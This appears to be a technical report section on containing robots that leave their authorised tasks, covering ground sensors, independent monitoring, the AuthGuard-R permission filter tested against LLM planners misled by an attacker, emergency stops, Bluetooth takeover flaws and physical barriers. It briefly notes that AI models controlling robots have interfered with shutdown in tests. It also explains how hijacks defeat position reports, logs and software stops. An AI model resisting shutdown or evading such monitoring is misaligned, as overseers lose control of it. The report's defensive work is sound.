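Some ground sensors classify what they detect, and they may misclassify a robot. The Engineer's *Sandia's super sensor system* describes software that sorts ground vibrations into those of four-legged animals, two-legged humans and vehicles. If the software classes a four-legged robot as an animal, guards will probably ignore it. A commercial ground sensor in a survey by DSIAC, an American defence information centre, has only the classes "personnel" and "vehicles". Pressure mats and strain sensors under stairs respond to weight. A 34 kg Spot robot trotting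 on two feet at a time puts about 17 kg on each, while an 80 kg person puts their whole weight on one foot at every step.

Video software has a similar limit. A program trained to recognise people and vehicles has no label for a robot, so it may mislabel the robot or raise no alarm. Older video motion detection compares successive frames and responds to any large change, so it should register a robot, but also passing headlights and windblown plastic bags.

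Some drone detectors work by picking up the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Sandia National Laboratories (2018) warned that an autonomous drone has no such link, so there is no signal to detect or interfere with, and it is hard to tell who sent the drone. The same would apply to a ground robot that follows a recorded route without a radio link. A magnetic switch on a door doesn't rely on a radio signal and registers that the door has opened, whatever came through it.

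A site can learn much about its ability to detect a robot by testing with its own. If the robot passes a sensor 29 times and the sensor registers every pass, the site can claim with 95% confidence that the sensor detects at least 90% of such passes. An older guide from the NRC already advises plants to test each segment of a perimeter alarm periodically if the system does not check itself. Adding a robot to those tests might take an afternoon.

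### What the robot reports and what the site observes

Operators get most of their information about a robot from the robot itself. The Swiss company ANYbotics makes a four-legged inspection robot called ANYmal. According to Moneycab's *ANYbotics beginnt Auslieferung von ANYmal X*, customers' staff run whole fleets from one central location, where they monitor each robot's status, battery, position and live video.

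A robot's own reports of its position and status are cheap and detailed, and they are good enough for noticing that it has run low on charge or stopped at an obstacle. They are much less useful when the robot has strayed, because a wrong map or a hijack can make it report a false position, which can also keep the geofence alarm from going off.

Surve and colleagues cite attacks that stop camera-based navigation systems from tracking their position. They also found countermeasures, such as checking one sensor's readings against another's, for several attacks on single sensors. But researchers usually test these defences against one kind of attack at a time, and an attacker who misleads several sensors together might get past them.

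Independent observation relies on people and equipment that the robot neither carries nor controls. The main sources of warning compare as follows.

| Source of warning | What it registers | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Position report and geofence alarm | where the robot's software places it | a wrong map, false sensor data or a hijack |
| Task log | the commands the robot's software recorded | a hijack or a software fault |
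| Robot's own video | the view from the robot | a hijack or a lost radio link |
| Fixed camera | whatever is in its view | darkness, a blind spot or an attacker on the site's network |
| Door reader | which pass requested which door, and when | a copied pass or an open door |
| Location tag | where the site's receivers place the tag | a flat battery or a missing tag |
| Guard on patrol | anything that looks wrong | familiarity with the robot |

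A wrong map makes only the position report and the geofence alarm unreliable, but a hijack can also compromise the task log and the robot's video. A hijack does not affect the other sources unless the attacker has also reached the site's network. A location tag, which is a small transmitter fixed to the robot, counts as an independent source only if it has its own battery and no data connection to the robot. A tag that relays the robot's own position estimate provides no additional evidence of where the robot is.

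The robot's reports are still useful, because a disagreement between them and the site's own sensors is reason enough to raise an alarm. If the robot reports that it is in the loading bay while a camera shows it outside the server hall, the control room can act without knowing whether the cause is a bad map or an attacker.

Some of the necessary equipment is already being developed for another purpose. FORT Robotics (2026), an American maker of robot safety controls, announced a system that uses building-mounted cameras and other external sensors to adjust how robots behave around workers. The company presents it as a way to prevent accidents and avoid needless slowdowns. The same cameras could show that a robot is in the wrong aisle if the software had a list of the right ones. But a system that controls robots as well as watching them must be connected to them, and an attacker who has taken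 over a robot might use that connection to reach the cameras.

### Checking permission as well as safety

A robot's safety software checks for dangers such as collisions and excessive speed, so it raises no alarm when the robot drives safely into the wrong room. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested this gap in *AuthGuard-R* with eleven actions that were physically safe but outside a robot's authorised mission, and seven authorised actions for comparison. A filter that checked only physical safety allowed all eleven unauthorised actions.

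They then added a second filter, AuthGuard-R, which compares each action with a mission file that the operator has signed cryptographically. The file names the robot and lists its permitted actions, objects, areas and times, and the AI that plans the robot's steps cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. With both filters, the system rejected all eleven unauthorised actions and accepted all seven authorised ones.

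The researchers built this small test by hand and chose the eleven actions so that the safety filter would accept them. The score therefore proves that the gap exists, but it can't be used to estimate how often a real robot would take such an action. The filter also correctly accepted all seven legitimate actions, but with so few trials, it could still wrongly block up to about a third of legitimate actions, which staff would not tolerate for long.

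In a larger test, two AI language models planned the actions while an attacker tried to mislead them. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced unauthorised actions in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The rejections could be useful to a control room, because the software rejects each action before the robot carries it out and records a reason. A run of rejections would suggest that something was misleading the planner, and staff could see this while the robot was still where it belonged.

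However, these tests used no simulator or physical robot, and the filter depends on a correct position as much as a geofence does. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that if the robot's software places it in Room 101 while it is in Room 103, the filter may approve an action in the wrong room. The filter also enforces whatever the operator signed, including mistakes. In an early run, the researchers meant to allow a return to base only when the battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission file and the filter accepted the return. AuthGuard-R looks promising against a misled planner, but it does little when the robot's software has the wrong position, so the site needs its own cameras and door records to detect that.

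### Door passes for robots

Several companies are now giving robots their own door passes. The trade-press notice *Autonomous robots access management in industry* reports a successful joint pilot by ANYbotics, the lock maker dormakaba and the identification technology company LEGIC at GE Vernova's Whitegate power plant in Ireland. A second dormakaba pilot, with Terra Robotics, tests a cleaning robot with automatic doors at Ennepetal in Germany. Moneycab's *Dormakaba testet mit Terra Robotics Zugangslösungen für Roboter* reports that the building's operator keeps control of the access rights there. This matters for containment because the site can cancel a robot's pass without waiting for the company that runs the robot.

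How much a door record proves depends on how the pass works. SDM, a security trade magazine, describes a version of Spot with a Bluetooth credential that communicates with HID door readers. Bluetooth has a short range, so the record is good evidence that the pass was near that door at that moment. In Boston Dynamics' *Access Controlled Door API Example*, software logs in to the access-control system over the network and tells it to open the door. That record shows that someone used the robot's login, but not where the robot was. An attacker with a copy of the login could open the door for a different robot or for a person.

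Door readers let a control room see which robot's pass requested which door, when, and whether the lock opened. A refused request may be the earliest clear sign of trouble, since a robot that keeps to its task has little reason to try a forbidden door. The times provide another check. A Spot robot walking at 1.6 m/s needs at least 125 seconds to cover 200 m, so if two readers that far apart record its pass within a minute of each other, someone has probably copied the pass.

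Door records do not show what a robot did inside a room, and they miss a robot that goes through a door someone has propped or held open. Each robot also needs its own pass, because if several share one, the record cannot show which of them went through.

### A familiar robot in the wrong place

Almost anyone would notice that an outsider's robot didn't belong in a server hall. The site's own patrol robot is harder to spot as out of place, because the officer who sees it on camera has probably seen it nearby many times. Even if the sensors work perfectly, the officer may identify the robot correctly and still dismiss the alarm.

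The remedy for failing to notice a robot in the wrong place or at the wrong hour is mostly better record-keeping. Software can compare each sighting of the robot with a list of its authorised tasks and alert the officer when they do not match. The site should keep the list itself and accept changes only from named people. If the robot's own system supplies the list, an attacker who controls that system can add the server hall to it.

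An unauthorised task is much harder to notice than a robot in the wrong place. A robot allowed to walk past a row of screens might film them for an outsider, and the walk would look like a normal night patrol both on a fixed camera and to a guard in the same corridor. A switch on a cabinet can register that the robot has opened it, but no camera shows where the robot is sending its pictures. The site's network records might show this, unless the robot uses its own mobile connection. A permission filter in the robot's software is therefore more likely than a guard to catch this kind of misuse.

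### Harmless alarms and the guard's attention

Robots doing authorised work also set off sensors. ANYbotics claims that its robots carry out more than 120,000 inspections a month for over 50 customers, according to MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy*. That averages about 80 a day per customer, though a single round probably includes many inspections.

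Suppose that a site's robots cause 20 harmless alarms a day, or 7,300 a year, and that one robot a year really strays. If the sensors register 95% of real events, the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 7,300) ≈ 1 in 7,700.

An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right. Spending two minutes checking each alarm would take about 240 hours a year. Staffing one post around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so each would handle about 1,700 harmless alarms a year and a real one roughly once in four years. Some would leave the job without seeing a real one. Electricity Today warns that even a relatively low rate of nuisance alarms can make security operators complacent, and these officers would have years of experience with alarms that were almost all harmless.

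A filter that removes nine in ten harmless alarms still leaves two a day. Even if it never discards a real alarm, only about one in 770 of the remaining alarms is real.

The NRC's older guide suggests combining sensors to raise the chance of detection and lower the rate of false alarms. The simplest combinations improve one but worsen the other. Suppose two sensors each register 95% of real events and each give 20 false alarms a day at random times. If either can raise the alarm, the chance of registering a real event rises to 99.75%, but the officer gets 40 false alarms a day. If both must respond within ten seconds of each other, the chance falls to about 90%, but false alarms drop to one every 11 days. Requiring both is well worth the lower chance of detection when false alarms are random, as when an insect settles on one sensor. But it doesn't prevent alarms from a patrol robot on its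 normal round, which sets off both sensors because both are working properly.

Software can filter out the patrol robot's alarms by checking them against the list of authorised tasks. If the list accounts for 98% of the 7,300 harmless alarms, 146 remain, which is fewer than three a week, and about one alarm in 155 is real. An officer has time to check those properly. But the software will also suppress the alarm for a robot that misbehaves at a place and time on the list, so the entries should be narrow. If a robot is due in one corridor between 2:00 and 2:10, its entry should cover only that corridor and those ten minutes.

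Monthly drills, in which a robot leaves its route without warning to the control room, would give staff about 13 strays a year to find instead of one. They would also let the site measure how often staff assess such an alarm correctly. A reliable estimate would take time, because even twelve catches in twelve drills are consistent with a true rate as low as 78%. A miss would be more informative than a catch, since the site could trace whether the sensor, the task list or the officer had failed.

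## Stop controls: switching a robot off

Once someone has recognised that a robot is outside its authorisation, a stop control may contain it faster than any guard, because guards have to travel to the robot and a radio signal reaches it almost instantly. In the earlier timing example, the fast robot with a working pass reached the server hall 47 seconds after the alarm, and guards almost never interrupted it. If the control room can halt the robot remotely and takes 20 seconds on average to decide and press the button, the chance of halting it before it arrives is 0.85, with the same 30% spread in every time. This assumes that the stop always works. If it works seven times in ten (an invented figure), the chance falls to 0.59.

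### Ways to halt a robot

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine at once, whatever it is doing. It may be a button on the robot's body or on a handheld transmitter. The operator may also be able to send a stop command from a distance. Someone standing next to the robot can take out its battery. The owner can set some robots to stop when they lose their radio link.

A stop button can either open a switch in the power supply to the motors or send a message to software that then stops them. The two kinds of button may look identical, but only the first works regardless of what the software is doing.

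| Way to halt the robot | What the guard needs | Would it stop a hijacked robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | to reach the robot and find the button | yes, if the button cuts motor power directly |
| Wireless stop | the right transmitter, in range | yes, if the receiver cuts motor power directly |
| Operator's remote command | a telephone number and someone who answers | perhaps not, since the attacker may block the command |
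| Removal of the battery | a robot that is already still, and perhaps a tool | yes |
| Loss of the radio link | nothing, if the link fails by itself | only if the attacker has left that setting alone |

### Stop categories and the standards behind them

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines them by what happens to the power supply of the actuators, which in most robots are electric motors:

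- Category 0 cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest without further control.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the motors bring the machine to a halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt in the same way but leaves the power on.

*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, says that only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for stopping a machine when there is danger. Category 2 is for changes of operating mode.

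All three categories concern only the motors, so a robot dog that has stopped in a server hall may still be filming it and sending the pictures out. Taking out the battery stops the filming too, unless the camera has its own battery. Guards who suspect spying therefore need to take out the battery as well as press the stop button, or at least cover the cameras.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, sets out how an emergency stop should work. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* explains that one person must be able to trigger it by hand, which suits a guard working alone. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an older edition, lists a red control on a yellow background where practicable and protection against accidental use. The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it.

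ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection, such as a fence around the machine. It was written for a worker who is standing beside a familiar machine and sees a colleague's sleeve caught in it. A button that complies fully with the standard may still be useless to a guard who meets a delivery company's robot in a corridor at night.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which are mostly arms bolted to a factory floor, and its 2025 revision includes cybersecurity requirements. In February 2026 the testing company SGS checked a series of robot arms against those requirements, including access control, secure communication and protection of the robot's settings. The same requirements would be useful for a patrol robot, but the British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. Driverless industrial trucks have their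 own standard, ISO 3691-4, which does not cover robots that have to balance.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

Category 0 works well for most machines because a machine without power usually comes to rest. However, a wheeled robot on a slope may roll downhill unless it has brakes that engage when the power fails. On a 20% ramp, the steepest that a K5 can use, a robot without such brakes could reach about 4.4 m/s after rolling 5 m, if friction is ignored.

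A walking humanoid is harder to switch off safely because it stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If the power is cut mid-step, it falls. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between these robots and safety standards, which assume that a machine without power is safe. Unitree's G1 humanoid weighs about 41 kg. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules, nearly five times the kinetic energy of a Spot walking at full speed.

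The usual answer is to replace the power cut with a fallback controller, a program that takes over when someone presses the button and brings the robot to a stable stand. Whether it succeeds depends on what the robot is doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the stoppability of a state x as

V(x) is the probability that, if the stop begins in state x, the robot reaches a stable stand within the time limit without falling or hitting anything.

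Sun and colleagues start the fallback controller from many states in simulation and record whether the robot ends up standing. They then train a neural network to predict the result from the robot's current state. The network can trigger the stop before the robot enters a state from which it could no longer stop safely. They also ran the trained network on a real G1 humanoid robot.

For stray robots, the main weakness of this method is that it only covers a known task in a known environment. A humanoid that has wandered into a stairwell is outside both, so the network's predictions may be least reliable when a guard needs them. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a controller that does not depend on the task. In simulation, it brought a G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training, and failed from the remaining 6,500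 or so. During a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall, so the system first decides which to attempt.

It is also unclear which stop category a balancing stop belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare theirs to category 1, but say a firm answer depends on whether the power ever goes off. If the robot needs power to stay standing, the stop looks more like category 2, which wenglor's definition rules out for emergencies.

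A standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft under consultation, according to ISO's listing in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that several stages remain, including a wider vote among ISO's members and final approval. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, gave a target of about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

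The draft covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, which would include many guarded sites. It excludes robots that a person steers continuously by remote control, as well as the hazards of use in nuclear environments. A data centre that buys a humanoid before 2028 will have no finished ISO standard for the robot's emergency stop to cite in the contract, and a nuclear plant may still have none after that.

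### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while a person reacts and the signal travels, and then it brakes. Its stopping distance is

distance = speed × (human reaction time + signal delay) + speed² / (2 × braking).

Suppose the reaction takes 1.5 seconds, the signal takes 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes at 3 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the robot covers 2.55 m before braking and 0.38 m while braking, about 2.9 m in all. At 5 m/s it covers 8.5 m and then 4.2 m, or 12.7 m. With the same assumptions, stopping from top speed takes 2.5 m for a K5, 5 m for a Vision 60 and 28 m for a Dot.

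At walking pace, nearly nine tenths of the stopping distance comes from the delay before braking, so better brakes hardly help. At 1.5 m/s, doubling the braking shortens the distance by 19 cm, while cutting half a second from the delay shortens it by 75 cm. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at the speed of a Dot the braking matters almost as much as the delay.

A guard standing in front of a walking robot with a wireless stop has to press it while the robot is at least 2.9 m away, or step aside. A humanoid may need more room, because it cannot safely stop with one foot in the air. If it takes another half second to put the foot down, it travels up to 75 cm further.

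These figures apply only if the person who notices the problem is carrying the control. If the guard has to telephone the operator and the command goes out two minutes later, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s will have covered 180 m. In the timing example, that takes it across the 150 m of open ground and, if it has a pass for the door, well into the corridor. Giving the guard a transmitter to wear on the belt therefore cuts the delay far more than a faster radio link would.

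### Whether the guard can use the stop

A guard may not know where a robot's stop button is. The sites described so far have robots from many makers, and the button may be obvious on one robot but under a cover or between the legs on another. Darkness and a moving robot make it harder to find. Even staff who work with a robot may have trouble, as when restaurant workers struggled to stop a humanoid. A site can deal with this cheaply for its own robots, though not for one that comes in from the street, by putting a photograph of each robot's button at the guard post and having every guard press each button once.

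Pressing a button on the robot's body also puts the guard within its reach. The risk is small with a 38 kg delivery robot moving at walking pace. With a humanoid, the guard may have to reach past moving arms, and cutting the power could make the robot fall on them. No guard could keep up with a Dot at full speed long enough to press its button.

A wireless stop lets a guard stop a robot without approaching it, but the guard needs a charged transmitter for that robot. If the only one is locked in the robotics team's office at night, the guard has no remote stop. A guard carrying transmitters for several robots could also use the wrong one under pressure, so a single transmitter that stops every robot on the site may be better. The guard might then halt ten robots to stop one, which is acceptable if restarting them takes minutes, but less so if some are humanoids on a staircase that could fall.

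The guard also has to be willing to press the stop button. Some people hesitate to switch a robot off, and a guard who might be blamed if a $175,000 robot falls and breaks has another reason to hesitate. A written rule that guards may stop any robot they cannot account for would at least remove the fear of blame.

### Stops that pass through software

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a factory safety system for a G1 that moved small cubes between two workstations. If a person crossed a row of light beams at the open side of the cell or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command to the robot over a wireless link. A program on the robot then had the walking software halt the robot and keep it balanced. The robot was also meant to stand still if the link failed, and to stay stopped until someone acknowledged a reset.

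Engineers can calculate how reliable such a system is up to the point where the command leaves the controller. In a comparable Siemens design, which Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the parts that detect the problem and decide to stop the machine would together fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. There is no such figure for the robot's side of the G1 system, where the computer that receives the command is not safety-rated, so nobody has shown how often it would fail to carry out a stop. This last step is the least certain, and making the earlier parts more reliable cannot make up for that.

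Those reliability figures cover accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws that could let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the G1. INCIBE, the Spanish cyber security agency, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and confirms that the attacker needs neither a password nor a pairing with the robot (*CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack can reach the computer that controls the robot's walking. Laflamme says in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) that an intruder could switch off collision detection and other safety checks.

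A stop command that depends on the same computer would be just as exposed. The altered software could receive the command and discard it, so the attacker would not need to break the button or jam the radio. The guard would see the robot keep walking and could reasonably conclude that the transmitter's battery was flat.

The flaws also undermine the idea of calling on one robot to replace another. A compromised G1 could attack others nearby in the same way, although Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room. The attack seems to have been hard to develop, since he spent about three months on the research. Unitree responded quickly, fixing part of the problem in its cloud service before he published and releasing new firmware, the robot's built-in software, on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that this firmware reportedly blocks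 the attack but that Laflamme has not checked it.

Other flaws add to the evidence against software stops in general, which would be weak if it rested on a single patched flaw. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier Bluetooth flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that affected two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports flaws in the control app for the Vision 60, a robot dog from another company. One let anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it and send commands, including the emergency stop. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

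The Vision 60 flaws show that intruders can also exploit an unprotected stop command. A burglar who can send it could switch off the patrol robot before climbing the fence. But if the maker protects the command with a password, a guard without the password cannot use it. A physical button partly avoids this dilemma, because pressing it requires standing next to the robot, whose cameras may already have recorded that person.

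Software can get in the way of a stop even without an attacker. In some tests, an AI model controlling a robot has interfered with the robot's shutdown.

### Cutting the power in hardware

The Siemens reference design ends in two contactors (heavy electrical switches), wired so that either one can cut power to the motors. Engineers can certify this arrangement because it is simple and they know how often such switches fail. They also don't have to trust the robot's software, because once the contactors open, a hijacked program or a badly chosen plan can't drive the motors.

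The danger of suddenly cutting power depends on the robot. On level ground, a power cut does little harm to a wheeled robot with suitable brakes. A four-legged robot may collapse, but from a lower height than a humanoid. Each power cut to a walking humanoid risks breaking the robot and injuring anyone beside it, so staff will want to be sure a cut is needed before making one.

False stops make this problem worse, especially with a wireless power cut. If the guard's transmitter sends a signal only when someone presses it, a jammer or a flat battery can prevent the stop. It is safer for the transmitter to signal continuously and for the robot to lose power when the signal disappears, but then radio dropouts also stop the robot. If a robot patrols for 12 hours a day and the link fails for more than a second once every 50 hours, a receiver that waits one second would cause about 88 false stops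 a year. If only one in ten of those dropouts lasts more than five seconds, waiting that long would cut the number to about nine, but a robot walking at 1.5 m/s could then travel 7.5 m after the signal disappears instead of 1.5 m. Either setting might be acceptable for a K5, but even nine unnecessary falls a year would probably persuade the owner of a humanoid to disconnect the system.

A timed power cut is a compromise between the two kinds of stop. When the guard presses the button, the robot's software has a fixed time, say two seconds, to stop it. A separate hardware timer then opens the contactors whether or not the software has finished. This follows the pattern of a category 1 stop. A hijacked robot could keep moving for those two seconds, covering 3 m at walking pace or 10 m at 5 m/s, but it could not prevent the power cut.

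For this to work without a fall, the robot has to finish in a posture it can hold without power. A robot dog can fold its legs and lie down. The humanoid controllers that Sun and colleagues and Ding and colleagues describe both finish in a balanced stand, from which a power cut would still topple the robot. Developers would have to teach the robot to kneel or sit instead. Kneeling or sitting would probably take more than two seconds, and a longer timer would let a hijacker move the robot farther. Until humanoids can do this, a site could keep them out of areas where it would need to stop a robot whatever the consequences, and use robots there that can lose power safely.

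## Barriers and restraint: what can hold a robot

If a robot's stop control fails or guards cannot find it, something must physically hold the robot. Barriers can do this before guards arrive, providing the delay needed in the interruption formula. Once guards reach the robot, they need a way to restrain it without putting their hands in its joints.

### What each barrier stops

There seem to be no published trials of common commercial robots against a range of ordinary barriers, so the comparison below is based on manufacturers' figures and on how each barrier works.

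| Barrier | Stops a wheeled robot? | Stops a four-legged robot? | Stops a humanoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door with a closer but no latch | rarely | rarely | rarely |
| Latched door with a handle | yes | yes, unless it has an arm | perhaps |
| Locked door, if the robot has no pass | yes | yes | yes |
| Stairs | yes | no | some models |
| Waist-high turnstile | tall ones | perhaps not | probably |
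| Two-door vestibule, both doors locked | yes | yes | yes |
| Tall fence | yes | yes | probably |
| Bollards | wide ones | no | no |

A door closer, the sprung arm that pulls a door shut, is a weak barrier without a latch. A robot can push only as hard as its feet or wheels can grip, which is its weight multiplied by the coefficient of friction. With a coefficient of 0.5, a 34 kg Spot can push with about 170 newtons, and a K5 with about 930 if its motors are strong enough. A closer light enough for an elderly visitor to push open gives way to far less force than that. A latch holds the door shut against pushing until something turns the handle.

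Spot can climb steps up to 300 mm high, so a loading dock a metre above the yard keeps it out of the building, although stairs would not. A robot already inside can still get out by walking off the edge.

Waist-high turnstiles are better at stopping people than at stopping robot dogs. Boston Dynamics (2020) gives the standing height of its robot dog Spot as 840 mm, so it could walk under a bar 900 mm from the floor. A full-height turnstile leaves no such gap.

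Fences work well against anything that cannot fly, and the weak point is usually the gate. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* (2026) recommend a fence at least 2.4 m high with a footing 300 mm deep. They also advise bars across any opening of 620 cm² or more whose shortest side exceeds 150 mm. That rule keeps people out, and probably Spot too, which measures about 950 cm² from the front even when folded. A small drone could still enter through a vent 24 cm square, which the rule leaves unbarred.

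A two-door vestibule is a small lobby whose doors never open at the same time. A robot with a pass for both doors can walk through it, but a guard who sees the robot enter can lock both and keep it there. The lock switch should be at the guard post and have its own wiring, so that someone who has hijacked the robot through the site's network cannot release it. The guard also has to check that nobody is inside with the robot.

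### What forced-entry ratings mean for a robot

Security doors and fences are rated by how long they resist people with tools. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard, gives each product a letter from A to H for the tool kit and a number from 1 to 20 for the minutes it resists. A C5 door, for example, withstands one attacker with kit C for at least five minutes. Kits F to H involve two attackers. The testers choose the methods they expect to work fastest, and the door fails if they can push a body-sized block, 400 by 225 mm, through it within the rated time.

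The European standard EN 1627 has six classes, RC1 to RC6, and its tests use a single attacker with mostly hand tools for 3 to 20 minutes. The Singapore Police Force warns against comparing its ratings with those of another system, because a door that lasts five minutes in one test may not last five minutes in the other.

No current commercial robot is likely to match a skilled tester with a crowbar, so a locked, rated door should hold a robot for at least the door's rated time. The LPS 1175 clock stops while testers rest or change tools, so a burglar usually takes longer than the rated time. A robot with a suitable tool would avoid some of that delay because it would not need to rest.

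More seriously, the rating applies only to a locked door. BRE Global counts a door that is latched but not locked as having no resistance if someone can open it from the attack side without a key. The same goes for an electric lock that releases when the power fails. A Spot with an arm can work a handle, so a cheap A1 door that locks itself would hold it better than an H20 door that staff leave unlocked. The standard also leaves out most electrical manipulation, so a rating is very little help in judging whether a door would stop a hijacked robot with a valid pass.

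### Vehicle barriers and the gap between the standards

Bollards and road blockers have their own ratings. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2023) describes a test in which a vehicle of known type, mass and speed hits the barrier once. If the barrier stops the vehicle, the testers measure how far it got. Frontier Pitts' *What is ISO 22343?* explains that they measure from where the barrier's face originally stood to the front of the vehicle's load bed.

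Any bollard that can stop a car can stop a delivery robot. A 1,500 kg car at 48 km/h has about 133,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 21 times as much as a Dot delivery robot at full speed. But bollards usually leave room for a wheelchair, and a robot that fits through a doorway will probably fit between them. Robomart's RM5, a road-going delivery robot, is about 1.42 m wide, so it could not pass between bollards 1.2 m apart.

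Neither kind of standard covers a fast delivery robot hitting a door. LPS 1175 excludes vehicle impact, and the ISO test uses cars and lorries and excludes slow nudging and ramming. A Dot at 32 km/h hits with about 17 times the energy of an 80 kg person running into the door at 3 m/s. The closest test is the one with heavy blows in EN 1627, but it is designed to imitate a burglar. A site next to a road where such robots operate could put a low wall or a sharp bend in front of the door so that nothing reaches it at speed.

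### Impact energy and the guard in the way

A robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A Unitree G1 humanoid walking at 2 m/s carries 70 joules if its mass is 35 kg, as Infobae reports, or 82 joules at the 41 kg given earlier. An 80 kg guard walking at 1.5 m/s carries 90 joules. The 159 kg Dot travelling at 32 km/h carries the 6,300 joules given earlier, 90 times as much as the 35 kg humanoid.

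Published limits for contact between robots and people come from work on factory robots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 derives them. Researchers in Mainz pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force at which pain began. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force that it allows for steady pressure. It then treats the body as a spring, so that the most energy it can absorb without pain is

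energy limit = force² / (2 × stiffness).

The blow does not deliver all of the robot's kinetic energy, because the person's body recoils. The part that goes into compressing the body is

energy absorbed = ½ × (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass) × speed².

If a guard's chest can take a brief blow of 280 newtons, compresses by one millimetre for every 25 newtons, and has 40 kg of the body moving with it, the energy limit is about 1.6 joules. These figures are illustrative, but of the same order as those in the specification. The robots compare with this limit as follows.

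| Robot | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy | Energy the guard's body absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 34 kg | 1.6 m/s | 44 J | 24 J |
| Humanoid | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 J | 37 J |
| Vision 60 | 51 kg | 2.4 m/s | 147 J | 65 J |
| Knightscope K5 | 190 kg | 1.3 m/s | 161 J | 28 J |
| DoorDash Dot | 159 kg | 8.9 m/s | 6,300 J | 1,270 J |
| Robomart RM5 | 1,000 kg | 11.2 m/s | 62,000 J | 2,400 J |

Every robot in the table exceeds the limit at full speed, Spot by a factor of about 15 and Dot by a factor of about 800. To stay within it, they would have to slow to 0.3–0.4 m/s. Mass matters less than one might expect. The K5 carries more than twice the humanoid's kinetic energy but delivers less of it to the guard, because it is slower and much heavier than the part of the body it hits.

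The speed in the formula is the speed at which robot and guard approach each other. If a guard runs at 4 m/s towards a humanoid walking at 2 m/s, the collision has nine times the energy it would have if the guard stood still. A guard who comes up from behind at the robot's own pace faces almost none. The worst place to stand is against a wall or a closed door, because the body cannot recoil and has to absorb all of the kinetic energy. The robot may then keep pressing.

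These limits are for pain, and exceeding them does not necessarily cause injury. Crash tests give a better idea of injury risk. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into dummies. With a total mass of 133 kg, it carried about 67 joules at 1.0 m/s, nearly the same as the humanoid. They estimated an adult man's risk of a broken shin at 7.7% at that speed and 33% at 3.1 m/s.

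A fall after the blow could do more harm than the blow itself. The adult dummy fell in three trials, and in one of them its head hit the concrete hard enough to cause a serious injury. Three falls are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the researchers found a risk of head injury from falls at every speed they tested. A helmet may therefore protect guards better than padding.

The 2025 revision of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 adopts the contact limits unchanged. It no longer treats any robot as safe for contact in general. A company can verify only a particular application, meaning a robot doing a certain job in a certain place. That verification does not cover a robot that has left its authorised task, so a guard should not rely on a label saying it is safe to work beside.

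### Holding a robot by hand

Friction gives a rough estimate of how many guards it takes to hold a robot back. If the guards' shoes and the robot's feet or wheels grip the floor equally well, the guards need a greater combined mass than the robot. By this measure, one 80 kg guard can hold a Spot, a Vision 60 or a small humanoid. A Dot starting from rest takes two guards, with no margin, a K5 takes three, and an RM5 would take 13. Weak motors would lower these numbers, and a wet floor under the guards' shoes would raise them.

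The estimate is too low for humanoids because it ignores their arms and legs. Infobae describes a shop in Saratov, Russia, where a customer pushed a robot on the shoulder. Seconds later, it moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms, and two employees had to hold it. In a video from what looked like a workplace, two men held another humanoid that was thrashing about. Nobody has published the cause of the second incident or the robot's model, and viral videos are weak evidence. Still, holding a humanoid could plausibly take two people, one for each arm, even though each of them outweighs it.

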